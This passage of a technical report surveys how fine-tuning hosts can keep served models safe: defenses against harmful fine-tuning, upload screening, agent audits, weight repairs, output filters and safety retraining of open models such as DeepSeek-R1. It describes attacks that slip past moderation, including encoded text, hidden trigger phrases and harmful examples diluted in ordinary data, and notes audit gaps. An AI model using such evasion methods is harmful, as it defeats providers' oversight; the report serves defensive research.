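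Fine-tuning five small models on 300 harmful examples for 20 epochs produced attack success rates of 96% to 97% with ordinary tuning, 63% to 69% with Lisa, and 2% to 9% with the adaptive penalty. Constrained fine-tuning, which uses a fixed penalty, already reduced the rate to between 4% and 14%, so adapting the penalty helped only modestly. The gain was larger when the training data contained a hidden phrase meant to trigger harmful answers. With the trigger present, attack success on Llama-3.1-8B was 21.0% with the fixed penalty and 3.7% with the adaptive one.

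If a provider's classifier recognized these 300 examples as harmful, the provider could reject the upload. The adaptive penalty should be more useful when the score is uncertain, since it reduces what the model learns from a suspicious batch without discarding it. The penalty doesn't require the original alignment data, and the provider can compute the base model's predictions once, before training, and store them.

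### What longer training does

Protection weakens with more epochs of training, and many customers train for more than a few. In *Understanding and Preserving Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs*, Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2026) compared several of these defenses on newer models. The table shows the attack success rate for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which was 1.5% before fine-tuning.

| Defense | 100 harmful examples, 5 epochs | 100 harmful examples, 20 epochs | Math problems, 20 epochs | Database code, 20 epochs |
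|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95.5% | 100.0% | 14.5% | 45.0% |
| Mixed-in refusals | 25.4% | 64.7% | 13.5% | 38.5% |
| Lisa | 12.0% | 55.8% | 11.9% | 32.4% |
| Secret prefix | 10.0% | 46.3% | 9.0% | 28.9% |

The last two columns matter most for ordinary customers, and the results there are discouraging. After 20 epochs of training on harmless code, mixed-in refusals had prevented only a small part of the damage. A provider can cap the number of epochs, but Zhang and colleagues found that accuracy on the customer's task generally kept rising with longer training, so a cap would usually lower it. They also found that the best balance between safety data and customer data varied by task. A wide range of settings worked for coding but only a narrow range worked for mathematical reasoning, so it is hard for a provider to choose one setting for all customers.

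Their own method removes the part of each update that conflicts with refusing. At every step, the provider computes one gradient from the customer's batch and another from a refusal. If the two point in broadly opposite directions, the provider removes from the customer's gradient the components along the main directions of the refusal's gradient. In two dimensions, if the refusal would move the model by (1, 0) and the customer's batch would move it by (−2, 3), the model moves by (0, 3).

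After five epochs on the 100 harmful examples, attack success for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct was 1.9%. After tuning on math problems, its math accuracy was 84.7%, compared with 84.9% without the defense. Surprisingly, Mistral's attack success fell from 23.6% before tuning on math problems to 1.8% afterwards, although the method is supposed to preserve safety rather than add it. Safety may have improved because the method keeps any customer updates that happen to favor refusing, but an independent test would be valuable.

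### Whether a host needs the original alignment data

Any company that runs the training loop can use these methods, but a vendor also has its own alignment data. In the *Lisa* experiments, the provider had this data too, because Huang and colleagues reused the examples with which they had aligned the model. Zhang and colleagues tested Lisa on models that other organizations had aligned, and it still lowered attack success considerably. Their own method used just one refusal, which they wrote themselves.

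A host could turn to public safety datasets, but these can do harm. In *GR-SAP*, Fang, Zhou and Chen (2026) compared two such datasets with safety data that the model generated itself. They prompted an aligned model to write requests on chosen safety topics, removed repetitive and irrelevant ones, and had the same model answer the rest. A separate moderation model flagged unsafe answers, which they replaced with safe ones. They then fine-tuned four models on five harmless tasks, including math, medical questions and sentence completion, with safety data making up 10% of the examples. The table gives the average share of harmful answers after fine-tuning.

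| Safety data added | OLMo 2 | Llama 3 | Qwen2.5 | Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.95% | 6.28% | 16.41% | 45.54% |
| Aegis (public) | 2.53% | 3.62% | 11.78% | 12.81% |
| BeaverTails (public) | 14.01% | 31.60% | 42.21% | 43.42% |
| Original alignment data | 0.60% | Not available | Not available | Not available |
| Generated by the model | 0.50% | 0.58% | 10.70% | 13.68% |

BeaverTails made three of the four models much worse, which Fang and colleagues blame on low-quality or noisy examples. Huang and colleagues used only its safe samples for Lisa, and Hsiung and colleagues replaced its answers with ones from Meta's aligned Llama 2. A host therefore has to check the answers in a public dataset before training on them, while a vendor already knows how its own data affects the model.

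The generated data did about as well as the original on OLMo 2, the only model for which Fang and colleagues had both. But so little went wrong with OLMo 2 that this comparison could hardly have revealed a difference. All the customer data was also harmless, and repeating the comparison with harmful examples in the upload would be a much better test of how much the original data helps.

The generated data also probably did not work by reminding the models of their original training. When Fang and colleagues trained Llama 3 on its own uncorrected answers, the rate of harmful answers fell only from 6.28% to 5.91%. Removing the unsafe answers brought the rate to 4.99%, and replacing them with safe ones brought it to 0.58%. Most of the benefit therefore came from teaching the model to refuse requests that it had previously answered. A host can produce these corrections once for each base model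 and reuse them for every customer.

The original data may still matter in ways these experiments don't measure. Without it, a host has to guess which borderline requests the developer wanted the model to answer, and may add refusals that contradict the developer's policy. A vendor can also repeat the reinforcement learning that shaped the model, using the same measure of good answers. Huang and colleagues list as a limitation that Lisa does not extend well to reinforcement learning from human feedback.

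### Should developers publish their alignment data?

Publishing a model's original safety training data would remove the vendor's advantage for that model. The Allen Institute for AI has published this data for OLMo 2 and its Tulu 3 models, so anyone hosting them can mix the original examples into a customer's tuning run. But publishing the data may also help attackers.

Hsiung and colleagues found that safety training tended to be more fragile when the alignment data resembled the customer's data. They aligned Llama 2 models on the safety examples most or least similar to a given tuning dataset, then fine-tuned the models on that dataset. The largest gap was in the 13-billion-parameter model tuned on dialogue summaries, where 80.3% of answers were harmful with similar alignment data and 70.0% with dissimilar data. The researchers infer that an attacker who can read the alignment data could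 choose training examples that do more damage, and they advise developers to keep that data confidential.

They did not test such an attack, and their results for deliberately harmful data are mixed. After fine-tuning on 100 harmful examples, the 7-billion-parameter model aligned on 5,000 similar examples gave harmful answers 67.0% of the time, compared with 69.7% for the model aligned on dissimilar ones. An attacker who can get harmful examples past the provider may therefore gain little from seeing the alignment data. The risk is more plausible for uploads that look harmless, where similarity had a more consistent effect.

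A host that generates its own safety data also has more difficulty keeping it secret, because anyone can prompt the same open model for similar examples. The vendor can also use its private data to help choose which model a customer tunes. Hsiung and colleagues suggest comparing each upload with the alignment data of several models and steering the customer to the model with the least similar data. A host can do this only for models whose alignment data it can obtain.

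### What customers give up

Too many refusals in the tuning data make a model refuse harmless requests. When Bianchi and colleagues added 2,000 safety examples to their 20,000 instructions, the model gave over-cautious answers to more than half of 50 safe prompts that only sounded dangerous, such as a question about where to shoot a photo. Its scores on three standard benchmarks barely changed, so a provider that checked only those would have missed the problem.

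Adding more safety data doesn't always improve safety. Fang and colleagues found that harmful answers often became more common again as the share of safety data approached 30%. On one set of test requests, Llama 3's rate of harmful answers after math training rose from 0.86% to 8.07% as the share went from 10% to 30%. They suspect that so much safety data makes the model less able to distinguish which requests to refuse.

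The effect on the customer's task is usually small but can be large. In most of the same tests, accuracy fell by less than one percentage point. Mistral's accuracy dropped from 82.4% to 73.1% on a pronoun-resolution task and from 56.9% to 52.7% on medical questions. These averages also omit customers whose work involves material that sounds dangerous. If the insurer wanted its model to help investigators recognize staged car accidents, general refusals about fraud could make it useless for that job.

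Such a customer might not know why its model performs badly, because it never saw the added examples. A provider could reduce this problem by disclosing how much safety data it adds, testing for over-refusal on requests like the customer's, and offering approved customers a different set of refusals. It can do this without revealing individual examples or a secret prefix. If customers write their own training loop, the provider can't rely on them to include the safety data.

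## What a host can do with weights it did not train

In a fine-tuning job, a host can add refusals, choose which uploads to accept, limit how far training moves the weights, and decide whether to serve the result and who may use it.

### Screening the upload

The cheapest check is to run a moderation model over the uploaded data before training. This stops most customers who upload openly harmful requests and answers.

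Screening fails when no single example looks harmful. *Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents* describes eight attacks designed to avoid content filters, including one that used encoded text and one that mixed ten adversarial examples into 990 ordinary ones. OpenAI's moderation model flagged nothing in most of the eight datasets. In the mixed dataset, it flagged some ordinary examples, including a passage about the fear of death, and missed all ten adversarial ones. A host that rejected uploads because of those flags would have blocked the attack only by accident, and would also have turned away honest customers with the same ordinary data.

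### Limiting learning rate, epochs and adapter size

A host can also limit how much the model learns from any upload. In *Antidote*, Huang, Bhattacharya and colleagues (2024) tested the effect of a lower learning rate. They aligned Llama-2-7B and then fine-tuned it for 20 epochs on 5,000 examples, 80% of them grade-school math problems and 20% harmful.

| Learning rate | Harmful answers | Math accuracy |
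|---|---|---|
| 0.0000001 | 52.8% | 4.3% |
| 0.000001 | 70.3% | 14.0% |
| 0.00001 | 80.1% | 23.1% |
| 0.0001 | 77.8% | 21.9% |
| 0.001 | 79.8% | 23.3% |

The lowest rate prevented much of the damage, but the model learned almost no math. By the time the rate was high enough for the customer's task, the model was about as harmful as it would get. (The high figure in the first row suggests that its alignment was weak to begin with.)

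Capping the number of epochs reduced harmful answers even less. After one epoch, 76.5% of answers were harmful, compared with 78.7% after 40. A cap worked better with Lisa, which alternates between safety data and customer data. With both, 55.4% of answers were harmful after one epoch, compared with 75.0% after 40 epochs of Lisa, but math accuracy after one epoch was only 4.5%.

Small adapters don't seem to help either. Hsu, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Safe LoRA*, tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 harmful examples, once with a rank-8 adapter on part of each attention layer and once with full fine-tuning, which changes all the weights. Attack success was 95.8% with the adapter and 95.5% with full fine-tuning. Emergent misalignment has appeared even with rank-1 adapters.

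Limits are still worth having, because they keep jobs within the settings at which the host has tested its other defenses.

### Constraining each update

Gradient surgery lets the customer keep a useful learning rate and edits the updates themselves. In *SafeGrad* (Yi, Li and colleagues, 2025), the host computes two gradients at every step. One, g, comes from the customer's batch. The other, a, comes from a batch of harmful requests, and measures how the tuned model's predictions have diverged from the base model's. If g · a is negative, learning the customer's examples would make the model less like the base model on harmful requests, so the host replaces g with

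g′ = g − (g · a / ‖a‖²) · a

and then updates the model with g′ + ρa, where ρ sets how strongly to pull it back toward the base model. Suppose g = (−3, 1) and a = (1, 1). Their product is −2 and ‖a‖² is 2, so g′ = (−2, 2), which is at right angles to a. With ρ = 1, the final gradient is (−1, 3).

This resembles the method of Zhang, Ma and colleagues, which also removes the part of an update that conflicts with refusing. Both methods can preserve performance on the customer's task because the conflict is small. Yi and colleagues measured the cosine between the two gradients, which would be −1 if they pointed in opposite directions. It was 0.02 for harmless data, −0.05 when a quarter of the data was harmful, and −0.16 when all of it was. At −0.05, surgery removes a component only 5% as long as the customer's gradient.

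Researchers tuned Gemma-3-4B on 1,000 sentiment-classification examples, a quarter of them harmful. After ordinary tuning, 53.8% of the model's answers were harmful, compared with 44.5% with Lisa, 37.5% when refusals were mixed into the training data, and 4.2% with SafeGrad. Accuracy on the customer's task was about 94% in every case. In a test with 10% harmful data, 20 safety examples worked as well as 200, so a host could easily write its own.

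The main drawback is the extra computation. SafeGrad used 27.7 gigabyte-hours of GPU memory, compared with 7.3 for ordinary tuning. A simpler version, which trains on refusals instead of matching the base model's predictions, used 14.4 but left 11.7% of answers harmful, compared with 4.4% for the full method.

The harmful examples in these tests were openly harmful and came from the same public collection as the safety examples. A disguised dataset might conflict so little with refusing that surgery would have almost nothing to remove.

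Removing a direction may also hold up better over long training than penalizing it. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) cites work in which a model learned to bypass a penalty on misaligned features by the second epoch. When the researchers projected out the misaligned directions instead, misalignment did not return in a second epoch.

### Testing the tuned model

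After training, the host can compare the tuned model with the base model. The auditing study used Claude Sonnet 4 as an agent with access to both models and the customer's dataset. The agent reads examples, forms a hypothesis about what the customer may be teaching, and tests it by questioning both models. It can also run a benchmark of 330 harmful requests, as written or adapted to the suspected attack, for instance with a system prompt copied from the training data. It then gives the fine-tuning job a risk score from 0 to 10, and the provider blocks jobs that reach a chosen threshold.

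The researchers ran 20 audits on each of 13 tuned models, eight adversarial and five harmless. All eight adversarial models had got past OpenAI's checks at the time. The table shows the share of audits of adversarial models that the agent flagged, at different false-alarm rates on the harmless models.

| What the agent could use | No false alarms | 1% false alarms | 5% false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
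| Standard benchmark only | 0.6% | 19.4% | 29.4% |
| Dataset only | 18.1% | 23.1% | 43.1% |
| Dataset and questions to both models | 5.6% | 20.3% | 40.4% |
| Dataset, questions and adapted benchmark | 45.3% | 47.7% | 57.6% |
| All tools | 6.2% | 56.2% | 60.1% |

The standard benchmark did badly because many of these models behave well until someone asks in the way the attacker planned, which the agent can learn from the dataset. Giving the agent more tools did not always improve the result, since an agent that can probe thoroughly also finds faults in harmless models. Some of those false alarms were reasonable, such as one for a model tuned on Kashmiri text that had occasionally stopped refusing harmful requests.

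The main result, 56.2% detection at a 1% false-alarm rate, is less precise than it looks because the false-alarm rate comes from one false alarm in 100 audits of only five harmless models. The researchers chose difficult models, so a host's ordinary customers might trigger fewer alarms.

Even with a true false-alarm rate of 1%, a host that runs 10,000 jobs a month, ten of them malicious, would catch five or six attackers and flag about 100 honest customers. The host should therefore investigate each alarm before closing an account. The study tested one way to do this, in which another agent reviews ten separate audits and does its own investigation. Using only the dataset and the models' answers to questions, this approach detected 49.4% of attacks with no false alarms.

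A basic audit cost about $1, while the tuning jobs in the study cost $120 on average. Ten audits and a review would presumably cost more than $10, which is a lot to add to jobs as cheap as the ones Fraser and colleagues ran.

A host has everything the agent needs. It also has the weights, so it can use tools for looking inside the model, which the researchers expect would raise the detection rate. But the agent assumes the base model is harmless and looks only for changes from it. A host that offers models from a dozen developers can't assume this, and should audit each base model too.

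### Repairing the tuned model

A host can reject a job that fails its tests, but a customer whose harmless data has eroded the model's refusals will still want a working model, so the host can repair the model instead. Some repairs also take so little compute that the host can apply them to every job, which makes sense when testing misses many attacks.

#### Safe LoRA

Hsu and colleagues use the aligned model and the pretrained checkpoint to work out which way alignment moved the weights. For each layer, the host computes

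V = W_aligned − W_pretrained  and  C = VVᵀ / ‖V‖

The host multiplies the adapter's update, ΔW, by a matrix C, which mostly keeps the part that lies along the alignment directions. If the result is very different from ΔW (a cosine similarity below a threshold τ), the host uses CΔW in that layer. Otherwise it leaves the layer unchanged.

Suppose a model has only two weights and alignment changed only the first, so that projection keeps the first number of an update and sets the second to zero. An update of (3, 4) becomes (3, 0), and the cosine between the two is 0.6. An update of (1, 4) becomes (1, 0), with a cosine of 0.24. At τ = 0.35, the host keeps the first update whole and replaces the second with its projection. But an update of (−3, 1) would also be kept whole, with a cosine of 0.95, although it moves the weights back toward the pretrained checkpoint. The method therefore depends on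 harmful tuning moving the weights mostly in directions other than the alignment axis.

Safe LoRA seems to work in practice. After Llama-2-7B-Chat was tuned on 100 harmful examples, Safe LoRA cut attack success from 95.8% to 3.0%, its level before tuning. But Hsu and colleagues projected every layer in that test, so the repair may have worked by discarding most of what the model had learned. A harder test mixed the harmful examples with 1,000 dialogue summaries. Projecting about 11% of the layers reduced attack success from 45.5% to 8.8%, while the score for summaries fell from 50.7% to 49.8%. For Llama-3-8B-Instruct, they had to project about 35% of the layers, and attack success fell from 20.6% to 10.3%.

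Safe LoRA needs both checkpoints, and several developers have published them. *SafeMERGE* (2025) applied Safe LoRA to pairs from the Llama 2, Llama 3.1, Qwen2 and Qwen2.5 families. *Safe Pruning LoRA* (2025), a related repair that prunes parts of the adapter, needs the same kind of pair.

A host without the pretrained checkpoint can make a substitute from the aligned model. Hsu and colleagues fine-tuned the aligned model on a few harmful examples and used that copy in place of the pretrained model, with almost identical results. A host can do this with any open model, so the developer's decision to withhold the pretrained checkpoint may matter less than it first appears.

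Weak alignment is a more serious obstacle. If the developer did little safety training, the difference between its checkpoints contains little safety to recover. *Dialectics of Alignment* (2026) got poor results with Mistral-7B-Instruct as the aligned model and had to use Zephyr-7B instead.

#### Antidote

Antidote requires no second checkpoint. The host runs harmful requests and answers through the tuned model and scores each weight j by

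score = |wⱼ| · ‖Xⱼ‖

where wⱼ is the weight and ‖Xⱼ‖ is the strength of the signal that reaches it. The host then sets the highest-scoring weights to zero. This took less than three minutes in the experiments.

Antidote had a modest effect. Averaged over uploads with 0% to 50% harmful data, it reduced harmful answers from 73.5% to 60.9% and accuracy on sentiment classification from 95.0% to 93.1%. On math problems, it reduced harmful answers from 77.8% to 65.3%, but it also cut accuracy by about a quarter, from 21.9% to 16.1%. Pruning more weights reduces harmful answers further but lowers accuracy more. When Huang and colleagues raised the share of weights pruned from 1% to 25%, harmful answers fell from 73.6% to 57.0% and sentiment accuracy from 95.0% to 80.1%.

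It is also doubtful that the method finds specifically harmful weights. Choosing the weights with harmless data left 68.5% of answers harmful on average, compared with 67.4% when Huang and colleagues used harmful data. Most of the benefit may come from removing influential weights of any kind.

#### Retraining on one example

The simplest method, from *Safety at One Shot* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026), has the most impressive results. The host trains the tuned model for ten more epochs on a single example, a harmful request about bypassing security checks paired with a short refusal. This takes one or two minutes of GPU time. The table shows attack success.

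| Model | Before tuning | After 100 harmful examples | After repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 1.5% | 95.5% | 0.0% |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 | 23.6% | 98.5% | 16.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 12.1% | 98.8% | 10.0% |

The repair barely reduced performance on the customer's task. When Llama had learned to write database code from a dataset that also contained the 100 harmful examples, the repair lowered attack success from 96.7% to 0.0% and the coding score from 97.3% to 97.1%. It also worked when the harmful behavior depended on a hidden trigger, and when the attacker had trained the model to answer the same request used in the repair.

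One example can be enough because different refusals push the weights in similar directions. Zhang and colleagues broke the gradient of a single refusal into its main directions and found that the top 20 accounted for 86% to 95% of its squared length, depending on the model. These directions overlapped heavily with those from a whole batch of refusals. The choice of example still mattered. On a damaged Llama-2-7B-Chat, general refusals reduced attack success to 0.3% or less, while a refusal about malware left it at 16.4%.

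Even a customer of a fine-tuning service can use the method. Zhang and colleagues repaired GPT-4.1 through OpenAI's service, using ten examples because that is the service's minimum. When the model had been tuned on harmless database code, the repair cut the attack success rate from 12.4% to 0.0%.

All three open models refused more often than they had before anyone tuned them. This may be purely a gain in safety, but the models may also be refusing more harmless requests, which coding and math scores would not show. The insurer's fraud investigators might be the first to notice. A repair that takes two minutes of training might also be just as easy to undo.

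#### Reversing emergent misalignment

A model with emergent misalignment may still refuse harmful requests, so training it to refuse more is not an obvious remedy. OpenAI's *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) traced the problem to internal features that represent misaligned characters, including one the researchers called a "toxic persona". Further training on a small amount of harmless data, which a host can easily get, could reverse the misalignment, even when the data was unrelated to alignment.

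Someone with the weights can also adjust these features directly while the model runs. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) did this in four open-weight models. Adjusting a single feature returned misaligned models to nearly their original rate of bad answers. Adjusting features in the opposite direction made aligned models misbehave in up to 62% of cases.

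A host should test such repairs with prompts that resemble the customer's data. Standard questions can fail to reveal misalignment in a model trained on insecure code mixed with harmless answers, and training on harmless data afterwards might hide misalignment in the same way.

### Filtering outputs and controlling accounts

While serving the model, the host can run a second model that reads each request and answer and blocks the harmful ones. Yi and colleagues used Llama-Guard-3-8B, an open moderation model from Meta, to count harmful answers in their experiments, and a host could run it on live traffic. Such a filter works no matter how the tuned model became harmful, including in ways the audit missed.

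Live monitoring misses much the same things as upload screening. A model trained to encode its answers will produce text that looks harmless or meaningless. Insecure software and subtly bad financial advice may also look normal. The auditing study left live monitoring to future work, so it gives no estimate of how many additional attacks a filter would catch.

Account controls make the other checks more effective. Suppose an audit misses 44% of malicious jobs. An attacker who can open new accounts freely will need between two and three attempts on average to get a harmful model through. If the host verifies identities and bans the customer after the first confirmed detection, the attacker will fail more often than not. This calculation overstates the host's protection, because the audit caught some attacks much less often than others and an attacker would choose one of those. The host can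 also delete the adapter when it suspends the account, immediately ending access to the harmful model.

### When the customer downloads the weights

Much of this depends on the tuned model staying on the host's servers, but hosts of open models often let customers download it. Together AI, for example, fine-tunes open models for customers, advertises the results as "100% yours", and lets customers run them on its cloud or download the checkpoint.

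Once a customer downloads the weights, the host no longer controls the model's prompts, internal features or answers. It can suspend the account, but the customer keeps a working copy. The effects of earlier screening and repairs last until someone trains the weights again, which an honest customer has no reason to do. An insurer running the model on its own machines, for example, would still benefit from a repair that restored the model's refusals.

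A malicious customer can undo the repair with another round of harmful training, or could have bypassed the host by downloading the open base model. The host can withhold only its hardware and convenience, which matters most for models too large for the attacker to train alone.

A host that offers downloads should therefore finish its audit and repair before it releases the weights, and should not release checkpoints saved earlier in the job. Together AI also lets customers resume training from a finished job, and a host with that feature has to repeat its checks after every continuation. A host could keep control of the models it tunes by refusing downloads, but it might lose customers who chose open weights because they wanted to own the result.

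## Whether a host can retrain open weights for safety

All of these measures leave the base model as its developer published it. But no technical barrier prevents a host from downloading a checkpoint, retraining it and offering customers the new version.

The retraining could be ordinary safety training, which makes a model refuse more harmful requests, or hardening against later fine-tuning. Most research on hardening assumes that the provider does its own alignment, but the provider doesn't have to be the original developer. Akram and colleagues hardened Llama-2-7B using public data and had no connection with Meta, so they were in much the same position as a host.

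### Microsoft's version of DeepSeek-R1

In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, an open-weight reasoning model with 671 billion parameters. It was poor at refusing harmful requests and avoided topics that are politically sensitive in China. Microsoft retrained it to change both behaviors and published the result as MAI-DS-R1, which GitHub added to its model catalogue on April 17 (GitHub, 2025).

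Most of the training data concerned the blocked topics. As Hassan, Chakraborty and colleagues explain in Microsoft's announcement, the team collected keywords, turned them into questions, translated these into various languages, and used R1 and internal models to write the reasoning and answers. This produced about 350,000 examples, to which the team added 110,000 safety examples from Tulu 3, the Allen Institute's public dataset.

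Microsoft tested the model on 320 harmful requests from HarmBench, a public collection, and on 3,300 prompts about blocked topics. Microsoft's *MAI-DS-R1* compares it with the original and with R1-1776, a version the search company Perplexity retrained to remove the political restrictions. The first five rows show attack success.

| Test | R1 | R1-1776 | MAI-DS-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All harmful requests, final answer | 44.1% | 48.1% | 20.9% |
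| All harmful requests, written reasoning | 39.4% | 32.5% | 13.4% |
| Copyright, final answer | 75.0% | 78.7% | 26.3% |
| Chemical and biological, final answer | 35.7% | 42.9% | 14.3% |
| Cybercrime, final answer | 51.9% | 50.0% | 38.5% |
| Blocked topics answered | 30.7% | 99.1% | 99.3% |

The improvement in the first row is less impressive without the copyright requests, such as those for song lyrics. The percentages imply that these made up 80 of the 320 requests and accounted for 39 of the 74 harmful answers that the retraining eliminated. Excluding them, attack success fell from about 34% to 19%. It fell much less for cybercrime than for most other categories.

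The model kept its general abilities. Its score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, rose from 86.7% to 87.0%, and its score on competition math problems stayed at 73.3%. Microsoft reported these figures itself, and they don't cover whether the model refuses harmless requests more often. Microsoft also warns that the model may still produce harmful content, and its Azure service uses a separate filter on requests and answers by default.

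### Other retrained models

The telecom company China Unicom retrained R1 for safety before Microsoft did. *Safety Evaluation and Enhancement of DeepSeek Models in Chinese Contexts* (Zhang, Lei and colleagues, March 2025) describes how the company retrained R1 and six smaller models derived from it. The training data contained about 50,000 examples and mixed safety instructions with reasoning problems so that the models would not lose their reasoning ability. On a Chinese safety benchmark, the average refusal rate for risky questions rose from 60.5% to 68.9%, and the rate of harmful answers fell from 2.8% to 1.3%. Coding scores dropped by 0.3 to 4.1 percentage points.

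Huawei and Zhejiang University released DeepSeek-R1-Safe in September 2025. Their *DeepSeek-R1-Safe 框架* ("framework") describes supervised training on safety examples they wrote in Chinese and English, based on laws and "core values", followed by reinforcement learning. The Standard's *China's Huawei co-develops DeepSeek model, improves censoring* reports that Huawei used 1,000 of its Ascend chips and that DeepSeek had no apparent involvement. Jackson's (2025) *Huawei Unveils ‘Safe’ DeepSeek Model to Meet China’s AI Content Rules* reports that the model blocked nearly 100% of 14 common types of threat but only a little over 40% of jailbreak attempts, in which the user disguises the request. Its general abilities stayed within 1% of the original model's.

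Huawei's definition of safety includes refusing politically sensitive questions, but Microsoft trained the same model to answer them. A host that retrains a model therefore decides what the model refuses, and a customer can't tell from the word "safe" what it will refuse.

None of these projects reported how the retrained model behaved after further fine-tuning. A lower attack success rate before that fine-tuning is weak evidence that the refusals would survive it, since Rosati and colleagues found that extra safety training did not protect Llama 2 against harmful fine-tuning. R1 and MAI-DS-R1 are public, so anyone with enough GPUs could fine-tune them on the same data and compare the results.

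NVIDIA comes closest to offering a hardened model as a product. Its *Safety for Agentic AI* is a recipe for testing an open model, training it further on NVIDIA's safety data, and deploying "the hardened model" behind runtime filters. NVIDIA reports that the recipe raised a content-safety score from 88% to 94% with no measurable loss of accuracy. But "hardened" here describes how the model behaves in use, and the score does not measure resistance to later fine-tuning. No host appears to have publicly offered a hardened version of another developer's model for customers to fine-tune, though one could be doing so without advertising it.

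### Technical obstacles

Eight obstacles could explain why hosts don't retrain open weights for safety. Missing alignment data, loss of ability, and adapters made for the original weights are technical problems. Licence terms are a legal one. The other four are mainly commercial: the cost of the work, customers who want the exact published model, the need to start again with each release, and competitors that still offer the original. The commercial obstacles look like the better explanation, except that nobody has shown that hardening works on very large models.

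Microsoft retrained R1 for safety without DeepSeek's own alignment data. *RealSafe-R1* needed even less outside material, because R1 itself generated its 15,000 safety examples under explicit instructions about when to refuse. However, *How Should We Enhance the Safety of Large Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that training on safe responses copied directly from R1 did little to improve safety. It attributes this to five risky patterns and reports much better results after correcting for them. It also finds that short or template-based reasoning worked about as well as long reasoning, which makes the data easier to produce.

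How much ability a model loses depends on the kind of retraining. Ordinary safety training reduced R1's abilities very little, while hardening with Booster did more damage to a Llama model in independent tests. R1 is about 75 times the size of Gemma-2-9B, the largest model in the Booster experiments described above. A host trying to harden R1 would be doing research, with no assurance that the method would work at that size.

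Adapters cause trouble for customers who already have one. If W is the original weights, H is the change that the host made in hardening them, and ΔW is the customer's adapter, the host ends up serving

W + H + ΔW

The customer trained the adapter ΔW to work with W alone. It will still load without an error, because the weights have the same shape, but it may perform worse or cancel part of the hardening. If the hardening change H is small, the customer may notice no difference. The host has to test each old adapter or retrain it on the customer's data.

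The same problem arises when a customer moves to another host that serves the original model. An adapter trained on the hardened model may not work properly there, and if it does, the customer has still lost the hardening. To solve this, the first host could publish its hardened weights, as Microsoft did with MAI-DS-R1.

### Licence terms

The licence is not much of an obstacle to retraining R1-based models. Microsoft distributes MAI-DS-R1 under the MIT licence, which lets anyone modify and sell the model as long as they keep the copyright and licence notice. Other open-weight models come with custom licences, so a host has to check each one. A host that modifies a model may also take on some of a developer's legal duties.

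### What retraining would cost

A rough estimate for a model like R1 suggests that computing power is not the main expense. R1 uses only about 37 billion of its parameters for any one token, and training takes roughly six arithmetic operations per active parameter per token. Suppose the host uses as many examples as Microsoft did, each example is 2,000 tokens long, and the model goes through them twice:

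460,000 × 2,000 × 2 = 1.84 billion tokens

6 × 37 billion × 1.84 billion ≈ 4.1 × 10²⁰ operations

Suppose also that a rented GPU costs $3 an hour and sustains 10¹⁴ useful operations per second, about a tenth of the peak speed of an NVIDIA H100. One ordinary run would then take about 1,100 GPU-hours and cost about $3,400. A hardening run with VaccineBooster, which needs about four times as much computation, would cost about $14,000.

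No host would retrain the model successfully on the first attempt. Twenty trial runs would cost about $270,000, and four engineers working for three months at $25,000 a month each would add $300,000. The total of about $570,000 could easily be wrong by a factor of three in either direction, because it depends mostly on how many attempts the host needs. It also excludes the cost of generating the answers and testing the result.

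The host needs many GPUs at once, even if only for a few hours. Full training typically takes about 16 bytes of memory per parameter. For R1, that is 10.7 terabytes, which requires at least 134 GPUs with 80 gigabytes of memory each. A small host could rent these GPUs. An 8-billion-parameter model would need about a fifth as much computation as R1 and far less memory.

Restoring refusals may take less effort for some models. Wang argues in *Finding & Reactivating Safety Mechanisms of Post-Trained LLMs* that later training masks a model's safety without erasing it, and that a lightweight method can bring it back. The example is a reasoning model built on Llama 3, which was good at refusing harmful requests before the later training. A model that never had much safety training has less to bring back, and restored refusals might not survive fine-tuning on the next customer's data.

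Serving the hardened model could cost more over time than training it. The model needs its own servers, and Huawei and Zhejiang University's guide lists a minimum of eight to run their version of R1. If only a few customers choose the hardened model, those servers will be idle much of the time.

### Commercial obstacles

If a host made $40 on each fine-tuning job, it would need 15,000 jobs on that one model to recover $600,000. A large cloud company might reach that number with a popular model, but a small host probably would not.

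Many customers will prefer the model the developer published. They may have chosen it for its benchmark scores, written prompts for it, or promised their own clients that they use it. An insurer that has spent three months testing R1 on claims letters has little reason to accept a slightly different model to guard against a problem it has never seen. Microsoft kept DeepSeek's models on sale, and Microsoft's *DeepSeek-R1-0528* lists this later version of R1 among the models customers can buy directly through Azure.

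Some evidence suggests that demand for retrained versions is weak. On Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, Microsoft recommends its *MAI-DS-R1* as a foundation for further fine-tuning. In October 2025 the model's page there showed only 284 downloads in the previous month and no outside company serving it. But few people can run a model of that size themselves, the download count doesn't include use on Azure, and the model was out of date by then.

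Microsoft's retrained version of R1, MAI-DS-R1, went out of date quickly. Microsoft took about three months to produce it, and about six weeks later DeepSeek released R1-0528, its own improved version. Huawei and Zhejiang University released their version of R1 nearly four months after R1-0528. A host can reuse its data and code for a new release, so the second round should cost less than the first, but it still has to run the training and repeat every test. In the meantime, it must either offer the new model without hardening or make its customers wait.

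A host with enough money may prefer to train its own model. In June 2026, Microsoft AI's *Introducing MAI-Thinking-1* presented a reasoning model that the company says it built without training on the outputs of other labs' models. A host that trains its own model controls every stage of training and no longer has to catch up with another developer's releases, but it has to pay for pretraining.

If one host hardens R1, a malicious customer can still tune the original model at another host, so the first host pays for hardening that mostly reduces incidents on its own service. Honest customers would still benefit if the hardened model lost fewer of its refusals when they trained it on ordinary data. But if the host also offers the original, customers who choose it don't get that benefit, and attackers will choose it too. The host would therefore need stricter screening and auditing for jobs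 on the original.

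## Services where developer and host overlap

A host may not need to retrain a model if it is the developer or works with the developer. Many services fit one of these descriptions, so developers and hosts are less distinct in practice than this report has suggested so far.

### Claude 3 Haiku on Amazon Bedrock

Amazon Web Services (AWS) sells access to many developers' models through its Bedrock service. Anthropic's *Fine-tune Claude 3 Haiku in Amazon Bedrock* (2024) announced that Bedrock customers could fine-tune Claude 3 Haiku. Anthropic had trained the model and kept its weights private. According to AWS, Bedrock made a separate copy of the model for each customer and trained that copy.

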